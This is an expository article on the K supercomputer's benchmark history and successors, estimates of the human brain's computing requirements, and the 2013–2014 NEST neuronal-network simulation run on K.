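K entered the TOP500 list in November 2010 in 172nd place, with 3,264 cores in four racks and a speed of 48 teraflop/s. By June 2011 it had grown to 672 racks, even though the earthquake and tsunami that March had hit suppliers in north-eastern Japan, and it took first place with 8.162 petaflop/s. It was faster than the next five machines combined, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system June 2011 to November 2011*. No Japanese machine had led the list since the Earth Simulator in 2004. The last rack arrived in August, and the complete machine reached 10.51 petaflop/s in a test on 7 and 8 October,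 in time for the November list.

K's lead ended in June 2012, when Sequoia, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore, reached 16.3 petaflop/s with about two and a half times K's energy efficiency. RIKEN was still finishing K's system software and planned to open the machine to researchers generally that November. A selected group had been using part of it since April 2011 for work such as screening drug candidates and simulating tsunamis. K therefore lost first place before most of its intended users had access, which supports the view that the money should not have been spent on pursuing rank.

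K then dropped down the list. It was 18th in November 2018, and RIKEN shut it down on 30 August 2019.

### Why HPL rank understates it

That same month, November 2018, K ranked third on HPCG, a benchmark on which speed depends mostly on memory access. It had ranked first until June 2018, when two new American machines, Summit and Sierra, overtook it. K's hardware was almost seven years old by then.

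K's HPCG score was 0.603 petaflop/s, or 5.7 per cent of its HPL speed. None of the top ten machines in the June 2026 HPCG ranking comes close to that share. The table compares K with four later leaders of the TOP500; the 2026 scores are from TOP500.

| Machine | First led the TOP500 | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2011 | 10.51 | 0.603 | 5.7% |
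| Fugaku | 2020 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |

LineShine is 209 times as fast as K on HPL but only about 36 times as fast on HPCG. Counting from November 2011, when K's hardware was complete, speed doubled every 23 months on HPL and every 34 months on HPCG. Most of this difference has arisen since 2020, when Fugaku reached 16.0 petaflop/s on HPCG. The best HPCG score has risen by only 37 per cent since then, while the best HPL score has risen fivefold.

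Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver numbers to the processor, explains nearly all of this. A K processor could fetch 64 gigabytes per second, or 8 billion 64-bit numbers, so it had to perform only 16 operations on each number to run at its peak. LineShine has to perform about 120. A program that does two operations per number would therefore run at 12.5 per cent of peak on K and under 2 per cent on LineShine. The measured HPCG scores, a little over 5 per cent of peak for K and 0.8 per cent for LineShine, are both somewhat under half of these estimates. Total memory bandwidth rose about 32-fold from K to LineShine, which is close to the rise in HPCG score.

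K did even better on Graph 500, the benchmark that follows links through a huge network held in memory. It first led that list in 2014, lost the lead once, and then held it from July 2015 until mid-2019, a few weeks before the shutdown. Its best score was about 38.6 trillion traversed edges per second. At that rate it could search a graph of 17.6 trillion edges in less than half a second. The Tofu network matters a great deal on this benchmark. In November 2011, K also came first in all four tests of the HPC Challenge awards, which cover HPL, memory bandwidth, updates to random places in memory, and Fourier transforms, which require processors to exchange data across the whole machine.

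How far K was ahead of its HPL rank therefore depends on the program. Programs that read data scattered across memory, including the neuronal-network simulation that neuroscientists ran on K, should have sped up much less over the next 15 years of supercomputers than HPL, the benchmark used for the TOP500. Programs built on large blocks of dense arithmetic, which include most artificial neural networks, sped up at least as much as HPL, and more where they could switch to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, for which K had no special circuits.

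### Fugaku

RIKEN and Fujitsu started work on a successor, Fugaku (another name for Mount Fuji), in 2014. It has 158,976 processors with 48 computing cores each and a newer version of the Tofu network. Like the K computer, it has no accelerators. Fugaku kept an HPCG share of 3.6 per cent, while its rivals fell to about 1 per cent, because its memory sits in the same package as the processor and is much faster to reach.

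Fugaku cost about ¥130 billion, not much more than K, and runs HPL 42 times as fast. In June 2020 it became the first machine to lead the TOP500, HPCG, Graph 500 and the low-precision HPL benchmark at the same time. Like K, it has since kept a higher rank on HPCG and Graph 500 than on the TOP500. In *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), Japan's science ministry, MEXT, lists it as third on both HPCG and Graph 500 in June 2026, but ninth on the TOP500 and tenth on the low-precision benchmark.

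In November 2026 intruders broke into Fugaku. Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* reported that they got in through the machine's public status page and may have taken the personal data and research files of more than 4,000 users. RIKEN blocked access on 14 November. According to Kiến Thức's *Hacker tấn công siêu máy tính Nhật Bản*, RIKEN took the machine out of service and gave no date for a restart.

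### FugakuNEXT

The next machine, FugakuNEXT, should start operating around 2030. Unlike K and Fugaku, it will have accelerators, and its developers no longer aim for first place, according to News On Japan's *Fugaku NEXT*. Renho had questioned that aim at the 2009 budget hearing.

Fujitsu will supply a general-purpose processor called MONAKA-X, and the American company Nvidia will supply graphics processors. Tom's Hardware put the development budget at more than ¥110 billion. Mynavi News' *「科学研究の産業革命」目指す 理研、AI＆量子活用へ新スパコン導入* (2026) reported that RIKEN and the two companies finished the basic design in February 2026 and had moved on to the detailed design by August. Some large choices remain open. RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System “FugakuNEXT”* (2026) compares wiring the graphics processors together in groups of four and in groups of 72, and leaves the type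 of memory to the detailed design. Production of MONAKA-X is not due until 2029 and will use a chipmaking process more advanced than any in today's supercomputers, which leaves little room for delay.

The same report sets a target of running existing simulation programs at least five to ten times as fast as on Fugaku. For AI programs, the target is 50 exaflop/s or more in practice, from a theoretical peak on the order of a zettaflop/s (10^21 flop/s), both in low-precision arithmetic. All this has to fit within 40 megawatts, slightly less than LineShine draws.

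FugakuNEXT's modest target for simulation is about what its planned memory would allow. Lockwood, whose website collects supercomputer specifications, gives its graphics processors a combined memory bandwidth of 800 petabytes per second. If the ratio of its HPCG score to bandwidth matched those of K and LineShine, the score would be between 85 and 97 petaflop/s, five or six times Fugaku's. News On Japan gives a similar speedup for conventional computing, about sixfold, and as much as 300-fold for AI.

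RIKEN is already preparing software for it on a smaller machine, Rikyu, which began operating in July 2026 with 1,600 Nvidia graphics processors. According to Mynavi News, Rikyu can perform more than 100 *kei* operations per second with 8-bit numbers, about seven times as many as Fugaku.

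## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second, one of the best known for the brain, equals K's target speed of 10 petaflop/s. Other published estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on AI forecasting, collected many of them and said that some "do not appear superficially credible". Much of the spread depends on whether an estimate covers the brain's functions, its cells or its molecules.

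In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the main estimation methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task that a brain can, given the right software. This is easier than finding the minimum. Studying an old brick bridge, for example, can show that 100,000 bricks are enough to build one without showing whether 50,000 would also work.

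### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from a part of the nervous system whose job a computer could already do. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement in an image, and so do robot-vision programs. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, argued as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports on edges or motion in one patch of the image.
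2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by neuron count and got 10^13. Either method also assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina, where signals flow almost entirely in one direction.

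The retina may also do more than detect edges and motion. Some recent deep-network models of retinal cells need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. For a million output cells that would be 10^13 FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the whole retina, unless the cells can share much of the work. Carlsmith treats these models as very weak evidence, and much simpler ones also do well. In one set of results, a simple model's predictions of how retinal cells respond to a film had a correlation of 80 per cent with the real responses, compared with 85 to 90 per cent between the real cells' responses to repeated showings of the same film.

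Moravec's total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Kurzweil applied the same approach to other regions in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. By Carlsmith's account, he scaled up a model of how the auditory system locates sounds and got 10^14 calculations per second. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons. At that rate of 10^4 per neuron, a brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^15. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he settled on 10^16 for matching the function of every region, ten times the cerebellar estimate.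 AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives his total for all living people as 10^26, which is 10^16 each for a population of ten billion.

### Counting synaptic events

Most published estimates multiply three numbers: the synapses in the brain, the spikes that reach each synapse per second, and the operations needed to represent the effect of one spike. With the low and high inputs that Carlsmith uses, the calculation looks like this:

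| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOPs per event | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The firing rate used to be the largest source of error. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike, which with 5 × 10^14 synapses gave him about 10^17 operations per second. At one spike per second and one operation per spike, the same number of synapses gives 5 × 10^14 operations per second. The argument for low rates is based on energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body does. His estimate for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second. Electrode recordings may overstate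 the average rate because they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. The experts Carlsmith consulted still tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second, and a rate of 10 would raise the top of the range to 10^18.

The simplest assumption is one FLOP per event. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so a program need only add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. This addition doesn't need high precision. Thomas Bartol and colleagues found in 2015 that a synapse's strength can carry at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable levels, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. If so, the fair comparison is with a machine's 8-bit speed.

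The upper figure of 100 FLOPs allows for complications. A real synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has compared brains with electronic circuits, estimated that reproducing that curve takes 40 FLOPs per spike. Synapses are also unreliable, releasing their chemical transmitter for only some spikes. Carlsmith doubts that this adds much, because drawing a random number from a simple distribution takes little computation. Erik De Schutter, one of his experts, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

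All these totals are based on the assumption that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every step. With steps of one millisecond, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, regardless of how often neurons fire. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering inefficiency rather than a requirement of what the brain does, which seems right for synapses whose strength isn't changing. Most published estimates of this kind share the same basic approach, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the approach is sound.

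### Does a neuron do more than add?

The synaptic count leaves out the neuron's "decision" to fire. There are at least 1,000 synapses for every neuron, so one might expect this to be negligible. But a model may have to check a neuron for firing every millisecond, while a spike reaches each synapse only once a second or less, and the two differences roughly cancel. The cost then depends on the model of the neuron. Carlsmith gives these examples:

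| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per step | Step (ms) | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI | 1 | 10 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for currents through the cell membrane | 120 | 0.1 | 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to a cortical neuron | about 10^7 | 1 | 10^21 |

The last row comes from 2020 work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, the best-known evidence that single neurons do more than sum their inputs. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, which needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

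Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which are found on the neuron's dendrites (the branches that receive signals). When the team removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Tracing the complexity to a known mechanism makes the result more credible.

Beniaguev and colleagues' network is still weak evidence that a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s. It gives only an upper bound, and they thought a smaller network would probably work. It also predicted the behaviour of a simulated neuron, in more detail than the brain may use. And predicting a system can take more computation than the system could itself perform. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a good test, which is to teach a single living neuron of this type to do something their network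 can do, such as recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very sceptical that it would succeed.

Dario Amodei, another of the advisers, gave a more general reason to expect dendrites to add only modestly to the computation required. Dendrites form a tree, and much of what they do amounts to adding up the inputs on a branch and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. If each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear function takes ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no branches needs 1,010 FLOPs per step. Dividing the inputs evenly among ten branches raises that to 1,120. A tree can't have more junctions where these operations occur than it has inputs, so branching can't increase the total by more than a factor of about 11.

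Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. Its baseline for dendrites is a model that uses one FLOP for every input at every step, whereas the synaptic estimate counts a FLOP only when a spike arrives. If each synapse receives one spike per second, 1,000 synapses together receive about one per millisecond, which requires one FLOP. If the neuron has 100 branches and a program must recompute each branch every millisecond, at ten FLOPs per branch, it needs 1,000 times as many FLOPs. Programs might avoid this by recomputing a branch only when its inputs change, but nobody has established how often that would be accurate enough.

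Simple models predict real spikes fairly well in some conditions. In slices of brain tissue, they have captured 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But those experiments inject current directly into the cell body, so they bypass the dendrites. Carlsmith concludes that simulating every neuron with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which would take 10^17 FLOP/s, would probably be more than enough, but considers dendrites the largest uncertainty.

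### Glia and chemical signals

The synaptic count does not include the effects of glia or neuromodulators. The brain has roughly as many other cells, mostly glia, as neurons. Biologists long thought that glia only maintained the neurons, but glia may also take part in processing. Neurons also release neuromodulators, substances that diffuse through the tissue and change how whole groups of cells respond.

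Carlsmith accepts that these processes may matter to what the brain can do, but finds it plausible that they add few FLOP/s. A signal that changes slowly and affects many cells at once needs fewer updates than millions of separate spikes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a preprint that uses the brain as a unit for measuring a civilisation's computing capacity, argues instead that counting dendrites, and then neuromodulators and glia, raises the estimate by orders of magnitude.

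For 85 billion glia to add 10^17 FLOP/s, each would need to perform about 1.2 million FLOP/s, as much as a neuron in the Hodgkin–Huxley model with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. That seems high for cells involved mainly in slower signalling, though a molecular model of each cell could easily require that much. Glia could more easily change the low estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s, since 120 FLOP/s per cell would double it.

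### Levels of simulation

A different approach is to ask what it would take to simulate the brain's parts, whatever they contribute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote a technical roadmap for copying a particular brain into software, based partly on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. They defined levels of detail and, for each, multiplied the number of parts by the operations per part and the steps per second. Their main figures are:

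| Level | What the program tracks | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^13 connections between groups of neurons | 10^2 | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Spiking network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8 × 10^15 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^16 |
| Metabolome | 100 substances in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^18 |
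| Proteome | 1,000 proteins and other substances in each | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^19 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 |

The spiking figure appears to contain an error. The roadmap allows 10 FLOPs per connection per step, and 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 is 10^19, not 10^18. Carlsmith also noticed the discrepancy. Many later writers quote 10^18, and other simulation researchers have reached it separately. Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM estimated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, who led a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue, gave 10^18 in 2012 for a very detailed simulation. In a 2018 talk, he gave 4 × 10^29 for a molecular simulation.

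Nobody knows which level of detail is necessary, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice. The workshop's participants informally agreed on a level between a spiking network and the metabolome, which differ by a factor of 10^7 in the computing speed they require, though people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". It estimates the computing requirements for two levels of detail from counts of neurons and synapses, and cautions that even the higher estimate is not an upper bound because both leave out neuromodulators and glia.

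A copy of one person's brain has to reproduce that brain's behaviour, which may take more detail than doing the same tasks. The estimates in the higher rows therefore do not establish the minimum computation needed for human-level performance.

### The limit set by energy

Landauer's principle sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. It states that erasing a bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) applies the principle to the brain. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

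Anders Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016. Carlsmith quotes him as using 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the standard value, which is why his limit is more than twice as high.

Converting bits into FLOPs requires a further assumption about how many bits each operation discards. An 8-bit addition turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it discards about 8 bits if the machine doesn't keep the inputs. At 8 bits per addition, the brain's energy would limit it to somewhat under 10^21 additions per second. The deep-network fits gave a higher figure, 2 × 10^21, so neurons can't literally be doing all the arithmetic in those networks, at least not if they discard information as ordinary computers do.

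The weak point of this method is its inference from what a brain does to what a computer would need. Landauer's principle applies only to operations that lose information, and a physical process that takes the brain little energy can take a computer many operations to imitate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit it gives.

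The brain almost certainly operates far below the thermodynamic limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If that holds for the whole brain, it handles roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second, close to the range obtained by counting synaptic events. The match is only suggestive, because a bit isn't a FLOP.

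### Communication

A brain spends much of its energy moving signals around. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts communication at about 95 per cent of neural energy use, and a cautious estimate from AI Impacts is at least 10 per cent. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) therefore measured the brain in traversed edges per second, the unit of the Graph 500 benchmark. It treats each neuron as a vertex, each synapse as an edge, and each spike crossing a synapse as one traversal:

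- At the low end, 1.8 × 10^14 synapses at 0.1 spikes per second give 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS.
- At the high end, 3.2 × 10^14 synapses at 2 spikes per second give 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

K's best score, 38.6 trillion TEPS, is within this range, although the graph it searched had only about a tenth as many edges as the low synapse count. Each vertex in the benchmark has 32 edges on average, while a neuron has thousands of connections. The benchmark's edges are also random, which should make them harder to follow than the brain's connections if more of the brain's are local.

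AI Impacts presents the result as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation. The method is usefully independent in that it doesn't require deciding how many FLOPs each spike represents. But Carlsmith's calculation also multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate to get the number of synaptic events, so an error in either input would affect both estimates. The method also counts only signals between neurons, not those within them.

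AI Impacts then converted TEPS into FLOP/s using the ratio found in a few supercomputers, and got 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This conversion is hard to justify because AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains and computers have similar ratios, and the ratio varies a good deal between computers. K reached about 3.7 billion TEPS for each teraflop/s on HPL, roughly twice the ratio AI Impacts used, so using K's ratio would roughly halve the estimate.

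### Is FLOP/s the right unit?

Brains don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so their activity is hard to translate into FLOPs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a paper on how many digital minds the world's computers could run, lists three difficulties: the exact timing of signals can matter, a neuron's chemical surroundings can matter, and chance plays some part. One could count a FLOP each time a neuron fires, or each time a connection could have carried a signal, and get very different totals for the same brain.

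Carlsmith replies that his estimates don't require the brain to contain anything resembling a FLOP. They assume only that some number of FLOPs would be enough to do the same tasks. This answers the worry about meaning, but he also assumes that memory and communication are always adequate. He acknowledges that in brain modelling these, rather than arithmetic, often limit a machine's performance.

Estimates of the brain's memory vary as much as those of its speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 10^14 bytes. He was reassured that this matched his 10^14 instructions per second, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network needs 80 times as much memory, because they assumed ten times as many synapses and gave each one 8 bytes, half of them to record which neurons it connects. Identifying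 one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, compared with Bartol's minimum of 4.7 bits for a synapse's strength. K had 1.4 petabytes of memory, enough for Moravec's figure but less than a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's.

### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates based on modelling the brain's mechanisms, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible on that basis. This range is meant to cover learning as well as the signalling described above. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gave a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers.

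Some of his caveats suggest that his estimate may be too low. He trained as a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, and suspected that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards lower figures. Neuroscientists can't record all of a neuron's inputs at once, and they don't know what task most circuits perform, so they can't check whether a simplified model still performs it. Even complete data might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of a microprocessor used in early home computers, in which they could observe and alter everything. They found patterns in the data but could not work out how the chip processes information.

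With so little evidence, estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption. Some experts start with simple models and add detail only when there is proof that the brain needs it, while others start with the full biology and want proof before leaving anything out. Carlsmith's range fits the first approach better, which is reasonable for someone who needs an estimate now, though the higher figures could still be right.

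### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent authors have mostly borrowed earlier figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same figure but raises it by one or two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. Its central value for the hardest tasks is 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with a hundredfold uncertainty either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 FLOP/s and 10^15 bytes, and says that the question "has no canonical answer". The narrower spread of these numbers comes more from relying on the same few older reviews than from new knowledge about the brain.

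*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives its own estimate of 86 petaflop/s to 1.72 exaflop/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs and by a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the maximum allowed by the time a neuron needs to recover between spikes. No brain could supply enough energy for all its neurons to fire at that rate. At one spike per second, the same formula gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, in the middle of Carlsmith's range. A second calculation in the preprint gives 6.24 exaflop/s, based on an estimated 7.5 exabytes of storage, which is nearly 1,000 times the memory in Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network.

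The table lists the main estimates. A blank means the source gives no figure of that kind, or none relevant to the method.

| Source | Method | Operations per second | Memory (bytes) | Communication (TEPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 instructions | 10^14 | |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Brain regions, scaled up | 10^14 to 10^16 | | |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Spiking network | 10^18 (10^19 from their inputs) | 8 × 10^15 | |
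| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10^16 | |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Metabolome | 10^25 | 10^18 | |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Spikes crossing synapses | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, 2020 | Deep-network fit, scaled to 10^11 neurons | 2 × 10^21 | | |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Brain mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 | | |
| Landauer's principle | 20 watts at body temperature | At most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures | | |
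| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | Maximum firing rate; storage | 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18 | 7.5 × 10^18 | |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Carlsmith's figure, raised | 3 × 10^16 | | |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026 | Earlier reviews | 10^16 | 10^15 | |

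## How much of a brain have supercomputers simulated?

Supercomputers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, in the CerebroSim run on LineShine (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, *CerebroSim*, 2026). But the model has very simple neurons and mostly random wiring, and nobody has shown that it does anything a brain does. More biologically realistic models are thousands of times smaller.

Most of the big simulations also run slower than a brain. K's largest neuronal simulation had a slowdown factor of about 2,500, meaning that it took about 2,500 seconds to simulate one second of biological activity. The arithmetic for that simulated second should have taken K less than a tenth of a second.

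### The run on K

The simulation used NEST, a free program for networks of spiking neurons. Markus Diesmann of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, led the team, which included researchers from RIKEN and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). They began adapting NEST in 2009, while K was under construction.

RIKEN announced the result in August 2013 in *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer*. The technical paper, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), came out 14 months later. It describes a slightly larger network, so its figures should not be mixed with those in the announcement.

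| | Announcement, 2013 | Paper, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.73 billion | 1.86 billion |
| Synapses | 10.4 trillion | 11.1 trillion |
| Processors | 82,944 | 82,944 |
| Average spikes per neuron per second | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Computer time for one second of activity | 40 minutes | 2,482 seconds |
| Slowdown factor | about 2,400 | about 2,480 |

The run time in the paper excludes another 793 seconds for building the network.

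RIKEN described the network as 1 per cent of the brain's. That is right for synapses if a brain has 10^15 of them, the top of the usual range. If a brain has 10^14, the figure is 10 per cent. By neuron count, it is 2 per cent. OIST compared the network's size with that of a small monkey's whole brain.

The comparison is only of size. The neurons were identical except that four-fifths excited their targets and one-fifth inhibited them. NEST picked each neuron's 6,000 inputs at random from the whole network and added random spikes from outside to keep the network active. According to both accounts, the run was meant to test the software and the machine, not to learn about the brain.

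Researchers had a scientific reason to want the capacity, though. Models of a cubic millimetre of cortex, which has about 100,000 neurons, were already routine, but only about half of a cortical neuron's inputs come from nearby neurons. Modellers have to invent the other half unless the model is large enough to include the neurons that supply it.

NEST advances such a network as follows:

1. Every 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron's voltage decays a little and rises or falls with the input that has arrived. If it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires.
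2. Every 1.5 milliseconds, which is the signal delay in this model, the processors exchange lists of the neurons that have fired. Every processor receives every list.
3. Each core looks up whether any of its own neurons receive input from the neurons on the lists.
4. Where they do, the core adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's future input. If both neurons are excitatory, it also adjusts the strength according to the timing of their spikes. Neuroscientists think that real synapses learn in a similar way.

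About 64 per cent of the synapses could change in this way. Many later and larger simulations have dropped that feature.

### Why memory set the limit

The team made the network as large as K's memory allowed. K's processors could each have handled more neurons, but K had no memory left to store their connections. The final network filled 1.07 petabytes, or roughly 100 bytes per synapse.

Very little of that memory stored the synapse itself. A synapse that could learn took 24 bytes: 2 for the address of the receiving neuron, 4 for the signal delay and the type of synapse, 8 for the strength, 8 for a record of recent activity, and 2 left empty to keep the data aligned. The simulator used the rest of the memory to find synapses when it needed them.

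The difficulty comes from spreading a randomly wired network over a very large machine. Each neuron had 6,000 targets on average, and K had about 664,000 cores. A given core therefore had less than a 1 per cent chance of holding any of a particular neuron's targets, and when it did, it nearly always held just one. The older version of NEST kept a list of targets for each sending neuron on each core, with room for many synapses of different types. On a small computer, each list has thousands of entries, so the memory used by the list structure itself hardly matters. On K, that memory was large compared with the single synapse a list typically held.

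The new version used a list that took much less memory when there was only one synapse to store. Kunkel and colleagues also reduced the memory needed for each synapse. The old format used 8 bytes for the signal delay, enough for delays of up to 58 million years. They cut this to 3 bytes, enough for 28 minutes. At around 100,000 cores, these changes together reduced memory use by a factor of more than three.

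They let K simulate larger networks on the same hardware. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* (Helias, Kunkel and colleagues, 2012) had put K's capacity at about 10^8 neurons with 10^4 synapses each. *From laptops to supercomputers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) predicted that the new code would handle ten times as many neurons, and the final run had about ten times as many synapses as the 2012 figure.

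The team left one source of memory overhead in place. Each core kept a table covering every neuron in the network, mostly to record that the neuron had no targets on that core. The table took about a third of a byte per neuron. For 1.86 billion neurons and eight cores, that makes nearly 5 gigabytes per processor, out of the 13.8 available to the program. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, it would have been about 230 gigabytes per processor. The table's size depends on the whole network, not on each processor's share of it, so this version of NEST could not have simulated a human brain even on a K with more processors.

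Random wiring was the worst case for memory because it has no regularities that a program could use to compress the connections. It also means that any processor may need to send spikes to any other. Real brains have far more local connections.

### Why one second took 41 minutes

The arithmetic in the 2014 run is easy to estimate:

1. At 4.5 spikes per second, 11.1 trillion synapses produce 5.0 × 10^13 synaptic events per biological second.
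2. An event takes one addition, plus a few operations if the synapse can learn. Allowing a generous 10 FLOPs per event gives 5.0 × 10^14 FLOPs.
3. Updating a neuron takes about 10 FLOPs, according to Kunkel and colleagues. With 1.86 billion neurons and 10,000 steps per second, that adds 1.9 × 10^14.
4. The total is 6.9 × 10^14 FLOPs, or of the order of 10^15.

At K's HPL speed of 10.51 petaflop/s, the arithmetic would take 0.07 seconds. The simulation took 2,482 seconds, about 38,000 times as long. Assuming 100 FLOPs per event instead of 10 raises the estimated arithmetic time only to half a second. At 10 FLOPs per event, K averaged 0.28 teraflop/s, about the peak speed of two of its 82,944 processors.

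Slow memory explains part of this. Spikes arrive from random neurons, so the synapses they activate are scattered across memory, and the processor waits for each one. But the same program was far more efficient on a small scale, so there must be another cause too. The paper reports that a single core took 35.5 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 11,250 neurons, again with 6,000 inputs each. Each of K's cores had only about 2,800 neurons, so at the same rate per neuron, K would have finished in 9 seconds. K's cores may well have been slower than the one in the small test, but not by the factor of 280 needed to explain the difference.

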